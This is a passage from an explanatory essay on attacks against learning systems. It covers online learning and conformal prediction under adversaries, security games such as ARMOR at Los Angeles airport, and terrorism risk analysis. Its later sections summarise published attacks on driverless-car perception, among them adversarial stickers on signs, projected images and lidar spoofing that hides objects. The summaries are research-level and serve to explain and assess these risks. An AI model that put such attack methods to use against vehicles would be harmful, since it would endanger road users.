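Since σ appears only inside a logarithm, even very weak smoothness can help. Pixel noise on a small colour image limited the density to about 10¹⁸⁴⁶ times the uniform density, which made the simple bound p/σ useless, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 4,250. Ignoring constants, the average regret for rules with a VC dimension of 1 would fall to about 1% after some 42 million rounds. Neural networks would need far more rounds because their VC dimensions are far larger, typically at least proportional to their number of weights.

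Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) uses a variant of Hedge for a learner who doesn't know which distribution limits the attacker. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) studies more generally which limits on the attacker's distributions make a set of rules learnable.

### Controlling how often predictions are wrong

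Some systems give a range of answers instead of one. A forecaster might give an interval for tomorrow's stock-market volatility and aim for the true value to fall outside it 10% of the time. *Conformal prediction* sets the width of such intervals using the errors of earlier forecasts. The usual guarantee requires the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning every order of the same data is equally likely. An attacker who reacts to earlier forecasts violates this assumption, and so does a financial crisis.

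Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the assumption by adjusting the target after each forecast. Let α be the desired error rate and αₜ the rate the forecaster aims for in round t. Let errₜ be 1 if the true value falls outside the forecast set and 0 otherwise. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a small positive step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set wider. A correct forecast raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine correct forecasts cancel one miss.

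For every possible sequence, the share of misses after T rounds differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If α₁ is also 10%, this is about 181/T. After 10,000 forecasts, between 8.2% and 11.8% must have been wrong. The bound holds because αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below zero, the forecaster gives the set of all possible values, which can't be wrong, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the forecaster gives an empty set, which is always wrong, so αₜ falls. This limits the sum of all the updates, which is γ times the difference between the allowed and actual numbers of misses, so that difference is limited too.

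Gibbs and Candès tested this on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. A version with a fixed target clearly failed at times for four of them. Its intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's miss rate stayed near the 10% target over two-year periods.

A forecaster could meet this guarantee while ignoring the data, by giving the set of all values nine times out of ten and the empty set otherwise. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods, but converting them into error rates still requires assuming that the chance of a miss changes smoothly with the target.

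An attacker can also influence which predictions are wrong. Suppose 1% of a bank's payments are fraudulent and its fraud detection system meets a target error rate of exactly 10%. The system could still misclassify every fraudulent payment.

### Low regret with many failures

Regret compares the learner with its best rule, which may itself fail often. Suppose a company has 100 versions of System A, each with a different bad input, and uses Hedge to pick one for each of a million requests. Each request makes at most one version fail, so the best version fails at most 10,000 times. Hedge therefore fails at most 11,517 times on average, about 1.2% of the time, even if an attacker sends every request. Picking a version uniformly at random would do slightly better here, but the company would need to know that the versions never share a bad input. If all 100 versions fail on the same input, an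 attacker can make Hedge fail on all million requests, and its regret is zero because every version fails just as often.

A developer who used Hedge to choose among several defences for a language model would face the same problem if a single attack worked against all of them.

Adding new rules or retraining a model might help, but Hedge's bound doesn't cover these changes. After nine rounds of attack and repair, a form of learning from mistakes, KataGo still lost 42% of games to a new attack. There is no proof that the total loss of ordinary neural-network training will approach that of the best possible network.

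The size of the losses also matters. If a missed fraud costs the bank 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the bank can count the fraud as a loss of 1 and the false alarm as 0.001. A regret of 1,517 could then mean that the bank missed 1,517 more frauds than it would have under the best rule.

### Failures that cannot be undone

An average over many rounds is useful only if the system survives them. Suppose the loss in each round is the probability of destroying the system in that round. An extra risk of 0.0015 per round, Hedge's average in the example, leaves a 22% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and almost no chance of surviving a million. To keep the total extra risk over a million rounds to 1%, the average extra risk per round would have to be about one in 100 million.

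*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that most regret guarantees implicitly assume every mistake can be repaired, because the algorithms learn by trying everything. The paper instead multiplies the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe in each round to get the chance of avoiding it altogether. The learner can ask a mentor what to do, and its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The learner never sees the probabilities, since in practice people observe only whether a catastrophe has happened.

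They first show that even if the mentor is perfectly safe, any learner that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They then give conditions under which both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help go to zero as the number of rounds grows. The mentor's policy must come from a known set with a finite Littlestone dimension, or from one with a finite VC dimension if the inputs are smooth. An action the mentor takes in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar situations.

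That last condition is plausible for a stop sign with a few altered pixels, which still means stop. It is less plausible for a payment order with one altered digit in the account number, unless the measure of similarity treats the two orders as very different.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to settings where actions permanently change the learner's situation. The learner follows an ordinary algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The guarantee applies to total regret over a planned number of rounds, for which the learner must set its parameters in advance.

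### Attackers who react to the learner's choices

Regret compares the learner with a fixed rule on the inputs that arrived, but an attacker might have sent different inputs if the learner had behaved differently. Suppose a company must decide each week whether to pay an extortionist. If it pays in the first week, criminals attack it every week from then on, and each attack costs the same whether it pays or not. If it refuses in the first week, they leave it alone. A company that pays has no regret in the usual sense, because changing its decision in any later week would have saved nothing.

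*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines *policy regret* to account for such reactions. It is the learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had by following the best fixed rule from the start, with the attacker reacting to that rule. In the example, a company that pays has a policy regret of one unit for every week after the first. The paper uses the same kind of trap to prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive attacker. With two options, every learner has one that it picks first with a probability of at least one half, and the attacker can make that option the trap.

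A learner can also achieve low ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. If some action always provokes an attacker into making every option equally bad in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating that action will have almost no regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

A guarantee is possible if the attacker reacts only to the learner's last few choices, which excludes an extortionist who keeps a list of everyone who has ever paid. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each choice for a block of rounds and then update using the block's average loss. Only the first few rounds of each block depend on choices from earlier blocks, so the average mostly reflects how the attacker responds to the current choice. Longer blocks reduce the effect of earlier choices but give the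 learner fewer chances to update. With the best block length, policy regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3) instead of the usual √T. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

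## Probability distributions over types of attacker

The extortionist wants more money, so he keeps attacking companies that pay. A defender who knows what an attacker wants can often predict how he will react. But attackers want different things, and a weakness that one would exploit may be useless to another. So the argument's fourth premise, that the chooser's goal leads to a failing input, holds only some of the time. A defender who can assign a probability to each *attacker type*, meaning a possible attacker with given goals and abilities, can again calculate a failure probability.

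### One guard and two warehouses

Suppose a company has two warehouses, A and B, and one guard, who watches A with probability c each night and B otherwise. Thieves make up 70% of potential attackers, and they gain 3 from a successful attack on A or 1 from a successful attack on B. The other 30% are saboteurs, who gain 1 at A or 2 at B. The guard catches anyone who attacks the warehouse he is watching, and a caught attacker gains nothing. The company loses 1 from each successful attack.

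Before the company hired the guard, the thieves all attacked A and the saboteurs all attacked B. If the company assumes they will keep doing so, it will post the guard at A every night and expect to lose 0.30 per attack. But thieves who notice this will switch to B, where they gain 1 instead of nothing. Every attack will then succeed, and the company will lose 1.00 per attack.

To do better, the company has to work out what each type will do for every value of c. Assume that attackers can learn c by watching the site for a few weeks, but can't tell where the guard will be tonight. A thief expects to gain 3(1 − c) at A and c at B, so he prefers A as long as c is below 3/4. A saboteur expects 1 − c at A and 2c at B, so he prefers A only if c is below 1/3. That leaves three cases:

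| Guard's probability of watching A | Thieves attack | Saboteurs attack | Company's loss per attack | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | A | A | 1 − c | 0.67 |
| 1/3 to 3/4 | A | B | 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c | 0.40 |
| 3/4 to 1 | B | B | c | 0.75 |

The best choice is c = 0.75, with a loss of 0.40. At that value a thief gains equally from either warehouse, and the calculation assumes he picks A, which is better for the company. The company can avoid relying on this assumption by choosing 0.74, where the loss is 0.404. But at 0.76 the thieves all move to B and the loss jumps to 0.76, so a cautious company might choose 0.70 and accept a loss of 0.42.

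The 0.40 is a probability over the attacker's type and the guard's random choice for the night. The company doesn't need to estimate how often attackers choose each warehouse, because that follows from c. An attacker who can see where the guard is standing succeeds every time.

### Why it can pay to commit first

The warehouse problem is a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it before responding. The strategy may be *mixed*, meaning the leader picks actions at random with stated probabilities. In the Bayesian version, the leader doesn't know which type of follower she faces but has a prior, which gives the probability of each type. She chooses the mixed strategy with the best average result, given that each type will respond in its own best interest.

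Letting the opponent see the strategy can help the leader. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, give an example in which the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. The first number in each cell is the leader's gain and the second is the follower's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader should pick the top row whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and picks left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to the bottom row, the follower picks right and she gets 3. If she commits to a fair coin flip between the rows, the follower still prefers right, and she gets 3.5 on average.

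Large games of this kind are hard to solve. In the warehouse example, we could check every combination of choices by the two types. But four types with eight options each have 4,096 combinations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of types. The general problem is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast on every case.

Paruchuri and colleagues' algorithm, DOBSS, uses the fact that each type responds independently of the others. It represents the four types' choices with 32 yes/no variables in a single optimization problem, which standard software can usually solve without examining most of the combinations. In a simulated patrol of two houses with 14 types of robber, DOBSS took less than a tenth of a second, compared with about 1,000 seconds for an earlier exact method.

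### If the prior is wrong

Suppose the company has the shares backwards, and only 30% of attackers are thieves. Its loss at c = 0.75 is then 0.60, while the best choice would have been c = 1/3, with a loss of 0.43. The table compares four choices under three assumptions about the attackers:

| Probability of watching A | 70% thieves, 30% saboteurs | 30% thieves, 70% saboteurs | Attackers who want only B |
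|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Watching each warehouse half the time leaves each one unguarded half the time, so the loss is 0.50 whatever the attackers want. This is the same kind of worst-case guarantee as in Yao's principle, and it needs no prior. It adds 0.10 to the company's loss if the original prior was right. The guarantee holds even for attackers with goals nobody foresaw, but not if they have an option nobody foresaw, such as a third warehouse with no guard.

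The best schedule can stay the same while the risk changes considerably. The company should choose c = 0.75 whenever more than half of attackers are thieves, but the loss at that setting ranges from 0.25 if all of them are thieves to nearly 0.50 if only slightly more than half are. An analyst who changes the prior and gets the same schedule can conclude that the schedule is reasonable, but the estimated loss may still be inaccurate.

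### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such a game in August 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints, and in November to assign dog teams to terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the program, ARMOR, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. It uses DOBSS. For each time slot, the police choose which roads to check, and each attacker type chooses a road or decides not to attack. The gains and losses depend on the potential damage, the attacker's abilities and the traffic, because attackers are harder to catch on busy roads. The largest game had 784 options for the police and eight for each attacker type. DOBSS solved it for four types within 80 seconds.

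Officers with special information can force or forbid a checkpoint. Frequent changes could make the schedule predictable again, so ARMOR warns officers when they force an option that should be rare or forbid one that should be common.

In the model, ARMOR clearly did better than choosing every option with equal probability. On one Friday, three dog teams scored 1.37 on ARMOR's schedule, while six teams assigned uniformly at random scored −1.47. These scores assume that the model's payoffs are correct and that attackers respond optimally, so they don't measure how much safer the airport became. Because the actual list of attacker types is secret, Pita and colleagues tested two illustrative types. The checkpoint probabilities barely changed as one type's share rose from 10% to 90%.

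In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) tested the assumption that attackers break ties in the defender's favour. The results for dog patrols hardly changed if attackers broke ties at random or against the defender. In laboratory games about pirates guarding treasure, volunteers paid according to their results did worse against ARMOR's strategy than against uniform random defence, whether they could observe the defence perfectly, partly or not at all. But the volunteers may not have behaved like real attackers.

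At the airport itself, seven stops at ARMOR checkpoints in January 2009 turned up firearms. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but "not conclusive". The count has no comparison group, and carrying a gun in a car doesn't prove that someone planned an attack. A comparison with earlier years would be hard to interpret, because a larger budget allowed the police to run several checkpoints at about the time they adopted ARMOR. They had previously run one a day, in a fixed, repeating order. It is also impossible to count the attacks that the new schedule deterred.

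Fare evasion is easier to study because it happens every day. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) tested game-based patrols on the Los Angeles Metro. The attacker types were passengers with different daily journeys, so the prior could come from ridership statistics. In a 21-day experiment, the game-based schedules did significantly better than random schedules that officers could adjust using their knowledge of current conditions.

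For terrorism, Delle Fave and colleagues could only run an exercise without real attackers. Eighty officers patrolled ten stations for 12 hours, and security experts judged the game-based schedule at least as good as one written by people. The researchers used separate games for fare evasion, terrorism and crime because they considered the three kinds of offender too different to treat as types within a single game.

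### The dispute over terrorism risk

Governments also have to decide how much to spend on protecting each of many possible targets. For defences whose benefit is proportional to their cost, *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) proves that the best allocation depends on whether chance or an opponent picks the target. The defender should concentrate spending where it reduces expected damage most if chance picks, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if an opponent does. Neither rule divides money in proportion to risk, which is the common practice.

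Suppose an attack would cause damage of 100 at site A or 80 at site B. Each unit of spending reduces the damage by 1 at A or 2 at B, and the budget is 50 units. If the sites are equally likely to be hit at random, the best plan is to spend 10 units on A and 40 on B, which leaves damage of 90 at A and 0 at B, or 45 on average. But an attacker who sees this plan will choose A and cause 90. Spending 40 units on A and 10 on B limits the damage to 60 whichever site the attacker chooses.

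The US Department of Homeland Security nevertheless used *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method engineers developed for accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. A common version multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and its consequences. Ezell and colleagues defended the approach in 2010, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from natural disasters or equipment failures.

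Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can react to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because he expects strong defences there, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, so he chooses the third. Any ranking the experts produce will then be wrong. If he instead chooses whichever attack they rank as most likely to succeed, any ranking will appear to be right, even a random one.

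Secrecy would solve only part of the problem, because the attacker may also learn things the defender doesn't know. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked against an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths from one kind of attack to 100,000, or from both kinds to 200,000. B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so a standard analysis recommends defending only against B.

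But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B will work, and switch to A if it won't. Defending against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. We can use their figures to calculate the expected deaths under three assumptions:

| What the attacker can learn in advance | Defend only against B | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
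| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that he picks A if both would work. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the plan with the lowest worst-case figure, an approach called *robust optimization*. Here that plan is to split the defence, which results in 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker can learn nothing but 198,000 fewer if he can learn everything.

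Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because he will then sometimes give up, but by their numbers it is lower when he can investigate neither. He then succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 72% if he can investigate both plans or only B. He always attacks if he can investigate only B, and attacks just 72% of the time if he can investigate both, but then every attempt works.

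Past attacks can mislead a defender as well, if they came from types she can't distinguish. Brown and Cox give these hypothetical records:

| Attackers | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both kinds of attacker. It looks less dangerous in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. Someone who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A, and that could lead elite attackers to switch to B, where they succeed almost every time.

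An attacker may also change how hard he tries. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) showed that more defensive spending can make him try harder to make up for his lower chance of success, or try less hard because the attack is no longer worth as much effort. For example, suppose an attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d), where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's spending, and success is worth 100 units of effort to him. If the defender spends 4, his best effort is 16 and he succeeds 80% of the time. If she spends 25, he raises his effort to 25 and succeeds 50% of the time. A forecast that assumed his effort stayed at 16 would have predicted 39%. If she spends 64, he cuts his effort back to 16 and succeeds 20% of the time, and if she spends 100, he gives up.

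These examples don't refute the use of probability itself. The warehouse company's figure of 0.40 depends on what the company knows, as Ezell and colleagues say all probabilities do, and it accounts for the attackers' reactions. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn and how he will decide. They object to replacing that model with a single expert estimate of how likely each attack is, and their examples support this objection convincingly. But game models still depend on experts. ARMOR's payoffs came from interviews with experts, and Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. Experts may find it easier to judge what a target is worth to an attacker than how often he will attack it, but the airport evidence doesn't test this.

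### Adversarial risk analysis

In 2009, David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed a method that keeps probabilities for the attacker's choices but derives them from a model of his decision. In *adversarial risk analysis*, the defender takes these steps:

1. Describe her uncertainty about the attacker's gains and beliefs by probability distributions.
2. For one possible defence, draw a set of gains and beliefs at random and work out what an attacker with those gains and beliefs would do.
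3. Repeat this many times. The share of draws that lead to each attack is its estimated probability under that defence.
4. Do the same for every other defence, and choose the one with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose the warehouse company isn't sure how much more thieves gain at A than at B. It thinks the value of c at which a thief switches to B is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. If the company keeps c at 0.75, half the thieves will attack B, and the loss will be about 0.58 instead of 0.40. The best choice is now c = 0.65, the highest value at which no thief switches, with a loss of 0.44.

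When the attacker sees the defence before he acts, adversarial risk analysis is much the same as a Bayesian Stackelberg game with very many attacker types. The methods differ more when neither side can see what the other has chosen. The usual game-theoretic solution then assumes that both sides share a prior and that each knows how the other reasons. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead has to forecast what the attacker expects her to do, which may depend on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Analysts stop after a few levels, when they run out of information to use.

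Both methods need a justifiable distribution over attackers. Where attacks are frequent, as with fare evasion, the defender can check the model's predictions against what people do, or use online learning, which needs no prior. Terrorist attacks are too rare for either, so the probabilities remain largely a matter of judgement. A defender who doesn't trust that judgement can instead limit the damage from the worst plausible type, as the company does when it watches each warehouse half the time.

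## Attacks on driving perception and safety claims based on mileage

Some people may want to fool a driverless car's sensors. Companies measure the cars' safety in ordinary traffic by counting crashes over hundreds of millions of miles. Security researchers study attacks by putting stickers on road signs or firing lasers at sensors, often in only a few trials. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but we can't calculate the risk from attackers by combining them.

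### How many miles a safety claim needs

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States.

Let F be the probability of a failure, here a death, in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. To rule out a rate of F or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%. The smallest sufficient n is

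n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

For F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, this is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the same calculation gives about 435 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

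The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. A software update changes the failure set, and a new city changes the reference distribution. A safety researcher's mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that the calculation can still expose claims that would be too optimistic even if nothing changed. The researcher prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the evidence developers already had, since nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions.

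### The crash record of a driverless taxi company

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's published safety data. The company compares its crashes with police records from the same areas. It excludes freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury figures for unreported crashes. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

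| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals follow from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures (3, 80 and 183), if we treat the human rates as exact. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

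The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only the crashes they judged a person would normally have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, or 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. If we again treat the human rate as exact, the interval for this reduction is about 60% to 76%. The result varied from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

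Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object that the comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer safety features therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the difference, although the insurer Swiss Re did that study with Waymo.

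The evidence is strong that these cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers on similar streets, but Waymo says it has so far driven too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. Its total also can't count towards the 275 million failure-free miles, because at least one crash was fatal. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault.

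### Attacks on cameras and lidar

In 2018, Eykholt and co-authors put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An image classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames. People could still recognize it as a stop sign, which fits the earlier point that inputs that cause failures can lie close to ordinary ones. The test used a research classifier and did not measure whether a self-driving car would stop.

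*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported attacks that consistently fooled the sign-reading system of one commercial car in real driving. In 2020, Nassi and co-authors used projected images instead of printed ones. A Tesla slowed down for a picture of a person, and a commercial driver-assistance unit accepted a road sign that appeared for an eighth of a second.

Many driverless cars also use *lidar*, which measures distances by timing laser pulses that bounce off objects. An attacker can fire laser pulses at the sensor to make it detect false objects or miss real ones. Earlier experiments used stationary sensors or vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h, with the attacker at most 15 metres away.

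In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that found and tracked a car's lidar from 110 metres away. With the car moving at 60 km/h, their object-hiding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. They also developed an attack on newer lidars designed to recognize their own pulses. At the same speed, it worked every time until the car was 40 metres away.

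In a separate test, they attacked a vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program. The program failed to detect a mock car ahead, and the vehicle crashed into it. This shows that the attack can cause a collision as well as a sensor error. However, Sato and colleagues say on their project website that they ran the hiding test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. These experiments do not show that the attack would make a commercial robotaxi crash at 60 km/h.

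### Testing the attacks on cars for sale

Carmakers rarely publish the models in their cars, so a real attacker might design a sticker against a publicly available model and hope it also works on the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on four popular cars from the 2023 or 2024 model year. They presented the study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

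They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from the car's sign-reading system. Each attack came in two versions, designed against different public models. They tried both versions on the stop sign for two of the cars and on a 25 mph speed limit sign for three, because not every car could read both signs. That made ten combinations per attack:

| Attack | Success on other research models, in the original paper | Successful combinations on cars for sale |
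|---|---|---|
| RP2, by Eykholt and co-authors | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and the other two worked every time. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. The attack that had looked strongest on research models failed on all four cars, even though its inventors had reported success on another commercial car.

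Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. In one, an attack that had worked less than 20% of the time on other research models worked in all three runs. Results on research models can therefore understate the danger to a particular car as well as overstate it.

With only three runs per combination, a combination that worked half the time would still have a 12.5% chance of failing every run. The cars also moved at only 5 mph, on sunny afternoons. On the other hand, the researchers could not see inside the cars' systems, so an attacker who found a way to optimize against one of those systems might do better.

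Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for as little as one second, even when the researchers then hid it for a minute. The cars cleared it from memory only after driving past its position.

This kind of memory makes real signs harder to hide. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a stop sign, and a sticker prevents each detection independently with probability 90%. The car misses the sign only if all ten detections fail, which happens 35% of the time. Memory also makes fake signs more effective, because one mistaken detection is enough. If the car has a 10% chance of mistaking a fake sign for a real one each time, it will do so at least once in ten chances 65% of the time. Real camera frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. When Wang and colleagues recalculated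 earlier results with memory included, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between roughly 50% and 90% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker knew the model.

### From a perception error to a crash

The rest of the driving system may or may not correct a perception error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier results of both kinds. In one, a patch on the road made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react. In another, attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time sometimes had no effect on a full system that also tracked objects and planned its route.

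*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) maps the steps between an attack and a crash. For a lidar attack that hides an object, the conditions for a crash include near-continuous interference at close range and a driving system that gives more weight to lidar than to its other sensors. A system that gives enough weight to its cameras might still stop the car.

Some newer systems use one learned model to plan a path from camera images, which may leave fewer separate checks. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test a patch that an attacker could print and place in view of such systems. On one drive, the collision rate for two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, but the patch never made them leave the road or drive the wrong way. Across the wider set of drives, the share of cases in which one planner came too close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. These figures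 are based on planned paths scored against recorded data, so they don't measure how often a real car would crash.

### Why the mileage does not measure resistance to attack

Let a be the number of attacks per mile and s the probability that an attack causes a crash. The rate of attack-caused crashes per mile is then

a × s.

Suppose that none of the crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles resulted from an attack. The same calculation as for deaths would then give 95% confidence that a × s was below 1.1 per 100 million miles during that period. But s could still be anything up to 100% if attacks were rare enough.

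Imagine two fleets that have each driven 271 million miles. Fleet A has a sensor weakness that always causes a crash when someone exploits it, but attacks have been very rare. Fleet B has faced many more attacks and resisted almost all of them:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Past attacks per million miles | 0.001 | 1 |
| Chance that an attack causes a crash | 100% | 0.1% |
| Expected attack-caused crashes so far | 0.27 | 0.27 |
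| Chance of no such crashes so far | 76% | 76% |
| Expected crashes over the next 271 million miles, with one attack per million miles | 271 | 0.27 |

The two fleets have indistinguishable crash records. But if someone publishes instructions for attacking Fleet A, and attacks on it become as common as attacks on Fleet B already are, Fleet A's expected number of attack-caused crashes rises a thousandfold.

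Attack experiments provide evidence about s but almost none about a. We also can't just multiply an experimental success rate by a guess at the attack frequency. The 6.67% figure averages over combinations that researchers chose, and it measures whether a sign appeared on the car's display, not whether the car crashed. An attacker who has tested his sticker on the vulnerable model would target that model and fool its sign-reading system much more often.

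The attack frequency also depends on s, because people are more likely to use an attack that works. How many people try it depends on what they want, as in the earlier models with several attacker types. One person can also affect many cars. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and passes one altered sign 100 times a day, that sign alone produces 175 attacks per million miles until the company notices it.

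Driverless cars could have a serious weakness to attacks and still be safer overall than human drivers. If attacks caused one extra injury crash per million miles in Waymo's cars, their rate would rise from 0.67 to 1.67, still less than half the human rate of 3.77. But the extra crashes could all happen in one place or to one chosen victim, and that concentration would not be visible in the average.

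### Whether attacks have injured anyone

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker injuring someone on a public road by fooling a car's sensors with a sticker, projected image or laser. People have interfered with driverless cars in other ways. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In one, an SUV driver appears to have backed into a Waymo car twice on purpose.

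The lack of known cases suggests that successful attacks of this kind have been rare, or that investigators have not recognized them. A crash report might describe the car's failure to detect an object without revealing that someone had hidden the object from the lidar. Even if there have been no such attacks, their absence is evidence about a but not about s.

### How standards divide the problem

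Carmakers use different standards for accidental failures and attacks. A car that misses a stop sign could fall under any of them, depending on the cause:

| Why the car misses the sign | Standard | What engineers assess |
|---|---|---|
| A camera component breaks | ISO 26262 | How likely the fault is, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how badly it could end |
| Low sun dazzles a working camera | ISO 21448 | Which conditions exceed the system's abilities, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
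| Someone designs a sticker to hide the sign | ISO/SAE 21434 | How much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is |

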